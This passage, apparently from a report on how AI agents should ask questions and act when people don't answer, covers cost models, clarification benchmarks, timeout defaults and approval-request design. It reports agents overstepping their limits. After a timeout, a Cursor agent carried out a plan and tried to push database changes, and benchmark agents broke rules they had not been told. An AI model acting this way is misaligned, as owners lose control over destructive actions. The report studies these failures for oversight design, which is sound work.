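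In the paper's example, $w$ and $\eta$ are 1, $a$ is 0.5, $c$ is 0.1, $p$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A success is therefore worth 1 + 1/0.5 = 3:

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected saving | Search again at a cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.13 | Yes |
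| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 | No |

The agent should search longer before asking when the penalty for interrupting, $\kappa$, is higher. If $\kappa$ is 1.5 or less, it should ask at once and search while it waits. It should ask after three failed attempts if $\kappa$ is 8, and after six if $\kappa$ is 60. When $\kappa$ is 60, the agent searches past the point where it would stop if it had already asked, because finding the fact would still avoid the interruption.

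The formula uses the average wait, but an agent that can see the owner's calendar could do better. If it knew the owner would be away for the next ten periods, a sixth search would be worth about 0.25 instead of 0.07, well above its cost.

### Why an agent with other work should ask sooner

Under the model, an agent with plenty of other work should often ask its question early rather than put it off. Suppose that $w$, $\kappa$ and $\eta$ are all 1, $c$ is 0.1, $a$ is 0.5, and there is an even chance that the records contain the fact. A single search would settle whether they do.

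An agent with no other work that searches first pays 1.1 for the period and the search. Half the time it then has to ask, which costs 4 on average: 1 for the interruption, 2 for the wait and 1 for the answer. The total is 3.10. The same kind of sum gives the other three expected costs:

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
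| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If an agent has other work to do, searching before it asks uses time it could have spent on that work. If it asks first, the person may answer while it works. An agent with nothing else to do loses no working time by searching.

Asking first also means the person has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. To test how general this is, the paper solved many other single-task cases. When one search might miss a fact that was there, an extra unit of independent work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of cases.

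However, the advantage in the small example depends on the exact cost of an interruption. If interrupting the person cost slightly more than 1.1 instead of 1, the agent with work to do should search first after all. Few companies know this cost so precisely, so the more useful lesson is that an agent should send its question before starting work it can do while waiting for the answer.

### Questions an agent can withdraw

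Asking first works in that example only because the agent can keep searching afterwards. With some tools, an agent that asks has to stop searching and wait for the person. Asking first would then cost 4.00, so the agent with one unit of work should search first, which costs 3.60. Letting the agent withdraw its question lowers the cost of asking first to 3.55, which makes it the better choice.

Letting the agent withdraw questions lowers the total cost but raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 50% to 75%. The agent asks when it would otherwise have searched first, and the person often answers before it can withdraw the question. In the wider tests with repeated searches, withdrawal lowered the cost every time, and in 19% to 40% of cases it also raised the number of answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* concludes that people should not judge agents only by how rarely they ask.

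That is right within the model, which assigns the same penalty to the hundredth question as to the first. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. If each extra question makes later answers a little worse, its true penalty is higher than $\kappa + \eta$, and a saving of 0.05 on 3.60 could easily disappear.

### Which question should the person answer first?

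A natural way to order waiting questions is to give each a score based on its urgency and on how likely the agent is to find the answer itself. The person would then always take the highest score. The paper proves that no such score can always be right, using three tasks with no independent work left and a person who is always available:

| Task | Wait cost per period | Chance that a search finds the fact |
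|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because the expected total loss is 6.100, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, which lowers the expected total loss from 7.650 to 7.360. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score calculated for each task alone would rank them the same way both times and be wrong in one of the cases.

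C can only get its answer from the person. If the person starts with B while A searches, there is a 75% chance that A solves its own problem and the person can go straight from B to C. If the person starts with A, B's search will probably fail, leaving both B and C waiting.

Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task changed the best order of the other two in 2% of cases. A developer with three agents can therefore reasonably use a simple score.

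For larger groups, the paper proposes a *pairwise* policy. It calculates the best possible cost $V_i$ for each task if it had the person to itself, and $V_{ij}$ for each pair of tasks sharing the person. The estimate for the whole group is

$$\hat{V} = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} \left(V_{ij} - V_i - V_j\right)$$

Each term in the second sum is the extra cost of making two tasks share the person's time. For example, suppose two tasks both need an answer, have no other work and have wait costs of 4 and 1. The person should answer the task with the higher wait cost first. If the person is available half the time, the other task waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost of sharing is 2. In every period, the policy picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost.

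On 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking, and 29% lower than that of having each agent finish its work, search once and then ask. Most of that gain came from weighing searches against questions. Compared with a policy that did this for each task separately, the pairwise policy reduced cost by only 1.1% on average in these small groups, but by 12% with 48 tasks.

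In a further test, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol carried out four purchasing tasks at a time, and a scripted person answered its questions. When searching was expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11% over the one-task-at-a-time policy if the person was rarely available, but nothing if the person was always available. Each setting had only ten groups of tasks and the savings varied widely, although 11% is close to the predicted 9%.

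### What the model assumes

In the model, every answer and every fact found by a search is correct. But the reviewers in earlier sections were often wrong, especially when they hurried. An agent's records can also be out of date, and finding an outdated fact could be worse than finding nothing.

The paper assumes that whether a person is available in one period doesn't affect whether they are available in the next. It acknowledges that real people are away for a whole meeting and then deal with several messages together, and suggests that agents should have their questions ready when the person returns to their messages.

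The policy also needs an accurate estimate of how often the person is available. When the estimate was 20 percentage points too low, the policy's average cost rose to 0.74% above the optimum, and its worst-case cost to 10% above. With that error, the simpler one-task-at-a-time policy did slightly better.

Agents in the model are also not allowed to guess. In practice, an agent can often continue with its best guess and redo the work if the guess was wrong. Suppose it needs to know which of two tables holds the current addresses, is 80% sure, and would lose ten minutes by choosing wrongly. By guessing, it would lose two minutes on average, far less than the 25 minutes it would spend waiting for the owner. This works only for mistakes that the agent can undo and that someone will notice.

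### Do agents know when they need to ask?

All of this assumes the agent knows a fact is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, so an agent could hardly ever succeed without asking. A simulated colleague supplied a missing piece only if the agent asked about it specifically.

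When given all the information, the four models tested solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39%. It solved 9% of the programming tasks, and no other model did better.

Newer models do much better. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 80. It is no longer true that agents in general can't tell when to ask. But the benchmark's tasks have deliberate gaps, and the agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available, so an agent may ask less readily in ordinary use.

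*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks about finding information, where users most often left things out, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked questions in more than 5% of cases. Of the models' 609 questions, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. The simulated users also contradicted the task in 9% of their answers.

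Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found that it matters what kind of information is missing. They ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Each of 48 tasks came in a complete version and in versions with something missing or ambiguous. The agents' requests got no reply, so the last column estimates what answers would have achieved, using the results of the complete versions:

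| | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Rules missing | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

An agent gets stuck when it doesn't know its goal, which gives it a reason to ask. But if it doesn't know about a rule, such as a ban on opening a certain file, it can finish the job and break the rule without getting stuck.

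Even when the instructions hinted ambiguously at the rule, the agents followed it in only 47% of runs. Answering their requests would have raised the share of runs in which they both completed the task and followed the rule from 34% to just 37%. The agent in the database example could also fail to ask, because it has a clear goal and a command that will work. Requiring approval for deletions is safer than relying on the agent to notice that it should ask.

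The harness can matter as much as the model. In the same experiment, agents running in a harness called NullClaw asked in 27% of runs where something was missing or ambiguous, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents stronger instructions to ask and an extra tool for asking. The share of tasks that Codex solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's share rose only from 3% to 15%. An instruction that works for one agent may do little for another, so companies should test it on the agent they use.

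Developers can also train agents to ask when instructions are vague, or have agents screen their questions before asking them. After training with the method in *CLEAT* (2026), an agent asked questions about 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with a similar rate of asking were much less accurate. *CONTRA* (2026) has a coding agent collect many possible questions and keep those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions, this method was better than three others at balancing the need to ask necessary questions against the need to avoid useless ones.

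Agents seem to have less trouble wording questions than recognising when to ask them. In *iPrefBench* (2026), phone agents often failed to see that a question was necessary, but when they did ask, their questions were almost always specific and answerable. Some questions left out options already on the screen, such as the colours in stock, so the user had to look them up.

### How long can a question wait?

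A late answer loses value if the agent has been building on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing information from tasks and giving it back partway through. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts on two of their three benchmarks, one with short tasks using online tools and one with code repairs:

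| Missing information | Given at the start | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source, online tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source, code repair | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the short tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work helped a lot, but learning it after 50% hardly helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer in the second half is worse than none, but their figures support this in only some rows. In code repair, even an answer after 90% of the work was much better than none, perhaps because an agent can still rewrite the code. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences are weak evidence.

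Three models were also free to ask whenever they liked, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three are old models, but building on a wrong goal should hurt newer models' work too.

An agent can't ask everything before it starts, because many gaps show up only during the work. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 11% of the gaps in a database task when it could read only the task description, and 61% when it could also explore the database. A short, harmless look at the data before the main work would let an agent ask more of its questions early.

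### What developers tell their models

Anthropic gives similar advice in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It warns that waiting for a person can take a lot of time, and it wants Claude to look for ways to avoid that delay, for example by finding a way to pose the question, making its choices clear and reversible, and continuing to work in the meantime. It also asks Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

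OpenAI puts more weight on agreeing on the limits in advance. Under its September 2025 Model Spec, the model and the user should share an understanding of what the model may do alone, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. This understanding could cover the rules that agents in *AM-Bench* rarely asked about, if the user remembers to mention them.

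For the database agent, both approaches lead to similar plans. It should look through the tables first, send the owner one message about those it may need to delete, and continue with the rest of the clean-up. If it finds in the query logs that the billing software still reads the customer table, it can keep that table and withdraw its question about it.

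## What should an agent do when nobody has answered?

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California used software agents to help run its meetings. The system, Electric Elves, gave each user an agent called Friday, which could tell colleagues that its user was running late, reschedule a meeting or volunteer its user to give a talk. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong when a Friday asked its user a question and got no reply.

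At first, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because no message told them whether the missing person was on the way. The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided alone. One Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

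Five minutes was a poor limit for most of these questions. Users took five minutes on average to answer questions sent to their office computer, an hour for those sent to a handheld device, and about two days for those about giving a talk. If reply times follow an exponential distribution, as the researchers assume, a five-minute limit cuts off 37% of office replies, 92% of handheld replies, and nearly all replies about talks.

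The researchers replaced the fixed limit with what they call a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of handing over the decision, gaining time and taking the decision back. They write H(5)A for "give the human five minutes, then let the agent decide". D stands for an action that gains time, such as announcing that the meeting will start 15 minutes late, so HDA means ask the human, delay, then let the agent decide.

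Friday worked out the best sequence for each meeting from the user's location, the time left and the harm that a delay or an error would do. Each postponement of a meeting could do more harm than the last, and the software did not allow a fourth. Users could add rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime.

From June to December 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues say the new version consistently made sensible decisions. The counts show that people kept using it, but they don't measure how often it was right.

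### How long to wait

For the strategy "ask, then act", the paper gives a formula for the expected value of waiting until time $T$. With the values of the reviewer's decision and of the default action held constant, it is

$$EU(T) = \int_0^T f(t)\,\bigl[V_r - W(t)\bigr]\,dt + \bigl[1 - F(T)\bigr]\bigl[V_d - W(T)\bigr]$$

Here $f(t)$ is the probability density of a reply at time $t$, $F(T)$ is the probability of a reply by time $T$, and $W(t)$ is the accumulated loss from waiting until time $t$. As before, $V_r$ is the value of the reviewer's decision and $V_d$ is the value of the default. The integral covers cases where the reviewer answers in time, and the other term covers cases where the agent has to act alone.

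The paper suggests finding the best $T$ by differentiating. It does not give the rule that follows, but the working is short:

$$EU'(T) = f(T)\,(V_r - V_d) - \bigl[1 - F(T)\bigr]\,W'(T)$$

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as this is positive. Dividing by $1 - F(T)$ gives

$$h(T)\,(V_r - V_d) > W'(T), \qquad h(T) = \frac{f(T)}{1 - F(T)}$$

The agent should keep waiting as long as the expected benefit of waiting another minute exceeds the loss from the delay. The expected benefit is the chance that an answer arrives in that minute, given that none has come so far, multiplied by how much better the outcome would be with an answer than with the default.

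Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of being at their desk. If they are there, their reply time is exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute; otherwise they never reply. The reviewer's decision is worth 60 more than the default, and each minute of waiting loses 5. At the start, the expected gain from waiting is 48 per minute (0.8 × 60), far more than the loss. But each minute without a reply makes it more likely that the reviewer is away. After 3.8 minutes of silence, the chance that they are at their desk has fallen to one in twelve and the expected gain to 5 per minute, so the agent should stop waiting.

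| Longest wait | Requests answered | Average gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 51% | 26.8 |
| 2 min | 69% | 36.0 |
| 3.8 min | 78% | 39.2 |
| 10 min | 80% | 34.0 |
| 30 min | 80% | 14.0 |
| 60 min | 80% | −16.0 |

In this case, waiting a couple of minutes too long does less harm than stopping a couple of minutes too soon. But the agent would do better never to ask if its waiting limit is more than about 44 minutes.

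The timeout in this example exists only because silence suggests that the reviewer is away. If the agent knew that the reviewer was at their desk, the chance of a reply would stay the same every minute, and so would both sides of the inequality. The agent should then wait indefinitely or, if the reviewer is slow enough, act immediately. At the Elves' reply times, it should wait for a person in their office (60/5 = 12 per minute, against a cost of 5) but not for a person with a handheld (60/60 = 1 per minute). With a constant chance of reply and a constant wait cost, the agent should never wait for a while and then act. Scerri and colleagues prove a related result, that an agent which has handed over a decision under those conditions should never take it back.

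A rising penalty for waiting can also produce a timeout. If each colleague sitting in the meeting room adds a penalty of 2 per minute, an agent waiting for an answer from someone in their office should decide alone when the seventh colleague sits down, because the penalty of 14 per minute exceeds the gain of 12.

The rule is based only on the chance of a reply in the next moment, so it can make the agent stop waiting too early if a reply will become more likely later. The database owner in the meeting will not answer before 3:25 but will probably answer soon afterwards. If the gain from a reply is 60 and each minute of waiting subtracts 1, the agent should wait the 25 minutes, even though the chance of a reply in the first minute is zero. An agent that can see the calendar should compare the total expected gain from a reply with the total loss from waiting.

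Choosing a good default matters much more than fine-tuning the timeout. In the invented figures for the customer table, keeping every table costs an average of $40 per request and deleting every table costs $20,000. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the reply times are the same and waiting costs $5 per minute, the best timeout is 3.3 minutes when the default is to keep the table and 9.7 minutes when it is to delete it. The agent waits only about six minutes longer to avoid a default that is 500 times as costly, because by then the reviewer is almost certainly away. Averaged over all requests, the unanswered ones then add about $4,000 per request if the default is to delete and about $9 if it is to keep.

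### When to buy time

An agent can sometimes stop the wait cost from building up instead of choosing between waiting and acting. Suppose that postponing a meeting by 15 minutes costs 10 in annoyance, and that nobody loses anything by waiting during those 15 minutes. With a gain of 60 and a wait cost of 5 per minute otherwise, the value of each plan depends on how quickly the person usually replies:

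| Average reply time | Best plan without a postponement | Postpone once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 minutes | 35.0 | 48.8 |
| 1 hour | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 days | 0.0 | −9.7 |

Postponing doesn't help if the person is about to answer anyway, or won't answer within 15 minutes even with the extra time. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where postponing was most useful when the chance of a reply was neither very high nor very low.

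The row for one hour also shows how an agent can postpone a meeting dozens of times. After 15 minutes without a reply, its situation is the same as before. If the penalty for another postponement is still 10, the agent will postpone again, and each decision will look correct. If the penalty for the second postponement is 20 because people are getting annoyed, the agent will postpone only once.

The database agent might gain time by renting extra storage for a day. If the only reason to hurry is that the disk is filling up, this could cost a few dollars and extend the time budget from ten minutes to a full day.

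### What to do when time runs out

No default action is safe for every decision. Each of the common ones has cases where it works well and cases where it fails:

| Default action | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Leaving an old table alone | Waiting to block a bank account while a thief empties it |
| Undo | Restoring a router's previous settings | Recalling an email that customers have already read |
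| Reach a safe state | Parking a car off the road | Stopping a burning train in a tunnel |
| Take a smaller, reversible step | Renaming a table instead of deleting it | Postponing a meeting almost 50 times |
| Ask someone else | Passing the question to another engineer who knows the database | Passing it to someone in the same meeting |
| Proceed | Choosing a name for a file in a draft | Changing a live database |

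Holding is the obvious default for destructive actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design that "fails closed", meaning that an action goes ahead only if every relevant control has explicitly allowed it. But a system that fails closed also stops protective actions, such as the block on the bank account. Besides allowing or denying an action, Tallam's design can narrow what the agent may do, defer the action until some condition is met, or roll it back afterwards. So far, Tallam has tested the core of the design but not a full system with live agents.

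Undoing a change works best when silence is a sign that the change went wrong. Some network routers restore their old settings after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the new ones. An engineer who has accidentally cut their own connection can't confirm anything, so the router restores the connection by itself. The same arrangement is less useful for the customer table. If the agent deletes the table and restores it in the morning, the overnight billing run will already have failed and the invoices will be late.

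Smaller steps avoid some of this because they leave less to undo. If the agent renames the table, any program that still uses it will fail visibly, and the owner can fix that in seconds. But the agent has to keep the renamed table long enough, because the mistake could go unnoticed for a month if billing software reads the table only once a month.

Another person or another agent can sometimes answer instead. In *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026), a system in which several agents share a task, an unresolved issue and its context go to a supervising agent after a timeout. That agent can clarify the request or reassign the work. Google's coding agent Jules uses a second agent to criticise plans that will run without human approval. According to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), this cut task failures by 9.5%. That is a useful gain, but the figure doesn't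 show whether the second agent catches plans that complete the task while deleting something the user wanted to keep. A supervising agent also can't supply a fact that only the absent person knows.

Coding agents ask many small questions, and they can reasonably proceed on these without an answer. If nobody says whether a button should be blue or green, the agent can pick one and mention the choice in its report.

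### Cars, trains and fighter jets

Vehicle engineers had to plan for people who didn't respond long before AI agents existed. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves within their lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a physical barrier between directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It sets out a detailed sequence of steps for the car to follow when the driver does not respond.

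The car first issues a *transition demand*, with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and keeps driving. Within four seconds, it must escalate the warning and include something the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand unless something serious has broken. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can take over any time before the car stops.

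The regulation requires only that the car stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, because a stationary car on a motorway is hardly safe. This could be the hard shoulder, but a car that can't change lanes by itself stops in its own lane. Stopping caused a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's stopped taxis were safe for their passengers but some blocked emergency vehicles.

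For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to respond, and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The demand must therefore come at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the event. Almost half of that time is for the default action of stopping. The designer of an AI agent should do the same calculation. If a backup takes an hour to restore, the agent must start restoring it at least an hour before the time budget ends.

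The regulation also requires the car to check that somebody could answer. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand at most 15 seconds later. These checks remove much of the uncertainty that the stopping rule has to handle. An agent could similarly check whether the database owner is available before starting a job that will need approval halfway through.

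Trains have had a simpler check for much longer. A *dead man's pedal* applies the brakes if the driver's foot leaves it. In January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs apparently kept the pedal down. The train derailed on a bend, killing seven people, including the driver. A *vigilance device* deals with this by requiring the driver to act at intervals, such as by pressing a button, and braking the train if the driver doesn't respond to a warning.

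A vigilance device shows that a train driver can press a button, but not that they are watching the signals. Drivers who have pressed it thousands of times may press it out of habit, much like people who approve an agent's requests without reading them. Similarly, a reply to an agent's "Are you still there?" shows only that someone is present.

The fighter-jet system Auto-GCAS takes control without requesting the pilot's approval. The US Air Force has used it in F-16s since 2014 to stop pilots from flying into the ground, for instance after losing consciousness in a tight turn. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When only an immediate recovery will avoid a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

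Auto-GCAS waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Under the stopping rule, waiting does almost no harm until the last point at which a recovery still works, and enormous harm after that, so the pilot can have until then to respond.

Some office tasks also let an agent wait until near the deadline before acting. Suppose a website's security certificate expires at midnight, renewing it takes five minutes, and the owner may want to switch to another provider first. If the owner hasn't replied for an hour at noon, the agent has no reason to renew it then, because it could wait until late evening. But Auto-GCAS can wait so long only because its designers know very precisely how the aircraft will respond. An agent that starts the renewal at 11:55 p.m. has no time for a second attempt if the provider's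 server is down, so starting at 10:30 p.m. would be wiser.

### Silence in approval gates and veto windows

When nobody answers, an approval gate blocks every action and a veto window allows every one. If a share $q$ of the proposed actions is harmful, a harmful one costs $L$ and a good one is worth $b$, then the veto window does better in the silent cases when

$$(1 - q)\,b > q\,L$$

This formula doesn't include how often the reviewer is silent, because more silence makes the wrong choice more expensive but doesn't change which arrangement is better. Deleting customer tables needs a gate, because the left side is $40 and the right side is $20,000. Suppose instead that an agent is deleting its own temporary files, that one file in 10,000 contains work worth $1,000, and that each unneeded file costs $1 to keep. The left side is then about $1 and the right side is 10 cents, so a veto window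 is better, and telling anyone may not be worthwhile.

The formula doesn't account for how little the company can learn from silence in a veto window. When nobody answers a gate, the work stops and someone eventually asks why, but when nobody objects in a veto window, the work continues and everything appears to be going well. After a month without objections, the company can't tell whether its reviewers read every message and agreed or muted the channel on the first day.

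People may answer a gate without understanding the request. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation needed the pilots' consent before it acted. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the automation carried out the instruction wrongly, and most often missed cases where it did more than they expected.

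That last result should concern anyone who approves an agent's commands. A reviewer who reads "delete the old customer table" may check whether the table is old, but not whether the command also deletes the reports that depend on it. The experiment did not include a veto window, so it can't show whether pilots would have done better or worse with one. It does show that requiring consent protects people less than it seems to when they have little time and poor information about what the machine will do.

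In a survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, pilots nevertheless strongly preferred automation that needs their consent, most often because they wanted to stay in control. When time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical, their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless they object.

It makes sense to stop requiring consent for non-critical tasks, but doing so because of time pressure is more doubtful, since a busy pilot is also less likely to notice something that needs a veto. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point. If a decision is both urgent and critical, the designer should try to get more time or find a better default before choosing between a gate and a veto window.

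### What agent software does now

Companies that make AI agents have given silence very different meanings, sometimes within the same product:

| Request | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's questions, for a time in 2026 | 60 seconds | The agent uses its own judgement |
| Claude Code's questions, since then | None by default | The agent waits |
| Approval requests in Anthropic's toolkit for developers, older version | 60 seconds | Counts as a refusal |
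| Approval requests in the same toolkit, current version | None | The agent waits |
| Devin's plans | 30 seconds by default | The agent proceeds |
| Cursor's requests to change mode | 15 seconds | May count as a refusal |

Claude Code's 60-second limit for answering questions annoyed many users. According to nocode.tech, the countdown became visible only in the last 20 seconds. When time ran out, the software sent the model a message that the user might be away, with an instruction to "proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far". If a user had answered only part of a multi-part question, the software submitted that part and the model guessed the rest. The limit did not apply to permission requests or plan approvals.

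Thariq, the engineer responsible, apologised in an online discussion and explained that unanswered questions had been blocking long jobs. One user agreed that this was a problem, having left the agent on a job that should have taken hours and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. But Thariq wrote that the limit should have been optional and that the company should have announced it. Thariq had not designed the questions as a safety check, but some users had come to rely on them as one.

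The difference between a permission request and a question is clear to the people who build the software, but not always to the user. "Which of these two databases should I clean up?" is a question, yet if the agent guesses the answer wrong, it could do as much damage as it would by running an unapproved command.

Anthropic then changed the default so that questions wait for an answer, and made the timeout a setting. According to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, a user can choose a limit such as five minutes, after which the agent continues with whichever option is then selected in the dialog. That option may not be the safest. Using a single limit for every question also repeats the mistake of the early Electric Elves, since a question about the colour of a button gets the same five minutes as one about which database to use.

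Anthropic's toolkit for building agents went through a similar change. An older copy of its documentation on jaan.to says that if no reply came within 60 seconds, Claude would assume the user had refused and try a different approach. In the current version, a request can stay open indefinitely. If the wait may be long, the program can shut down and resume from the saved session when the answer arrives, so waiting over a weekend uses almost no computing time.

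Treating silence as a refusal can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the agent asked for. In a reply on Cursor's forum, under the heading *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a representative explained that requests to change mode expire after 15 seconds. If a request expires while the user is working in another window, the software reports to the agent that the user rejected the change. In Plan mode, the agent is supposed to plan before it edits anything, so refusing a switch to that mode can leave it free to start editing.

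A false refusal can also mislead the agent about what the user wants. An agent told "no" to one way of doing a task will look for another, which may be worse. It would be more accurate to tell the agent that nobody has answered, as Claude Code's message did, and to specify separately what it may do then. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, comes close to this. It allows 15.5 minutes for a call that needs approval, including ten minutes for the approval itself, and reports a failure rather than a refusal if the whole call times out.

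Cognition's coding agent, Devin, uses a veto window for its plans. Cognition's *Interactive Planning* says that by default Devin waits 30 seconds for feedback and then starts work, though users can tell it to wait for approval. Thirty seconds is too short to check a detailed plan with code excerpts, even for someone already looking at the screen. This may not matter much for ordinary coding, because the user can usually discard the code afterwards. But users should choose approval when a plan includes changes to a live database.

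In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a Cursor user reported that the agent's questions timed out during planning, and that the agent then carried out the plan and tried to push changes to a database. This is a single bug report, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can attach a timer to a question, and when the timer runs out, the program displaying the question may answer it. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, reports that at the end of July there was still no setting to turn this off. Telling Codex not to set a timer did not always work, so Mercer recommends a small script that removes the timer before the question appears.

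*Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test version of Codex from September in which the agent keeps working while its questions wait in a list for the user to answer or skip. New questions show a countdown, which disappears when the user opens the question or starts typing, so the time limit applies only to users who may be away.

That is a sensible way to keep a harmless question from blocking the work. It would be wrong for a veto window, because someone who hasn't seen a proposal can't have agreed to it. The veto countdown should start only when the reviewer opens the message, and an unopened message should count as no answer.

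An agent should still accept an answer after the time limit if it can act on it. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a Cursor user reported that the question stayed on the screen after it had timed out and still appeared to accept answers, but the agent ignored them. A driver, by contrast, can still take over while the car is braking to a stop. Likewise, if the database owner comes out of the meeting at 3:25 and answers "keep it", the agent should act on that answer. If it has only renamed the table, it can change the name back.

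## How should the request and the people behind it be organised?

A good default action limits the harm when nobody answers. A company can also get faster and better answers by changing what the request contains, who receives it, and how many decisions people make in advance. Experiments support some of these changes, while others are based only on what experienced teams do.

### What the request should contain

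Here is a poor approval request for the customer table:

> The agent wants to run a command on the database. Allow? [Yes] [Always] [No]

The owner can't tell from this what the command would do or how bad a mistake would be. A better request might read:

> Delete the table "customers_old" from the live database?
>
> Effect: removes 48,000 customer records and two reports that depend on them.
>
> Undo: only by restoring last night's backup, which takes about an hour.
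>
> Your instruction: "Remove tables that nothing uses."
>
> Evidence: no program has read the table in 90 days. Jobs that run once a year would not show up. [See the log]
>
> Time: answer by 3:10. If you don't, the table stays and the agent continues with other work.
>
> [Keep it] [Rename it for now] [Delete it] [I can't tell]

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested several of these elements. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions, on one of four screens:

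| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

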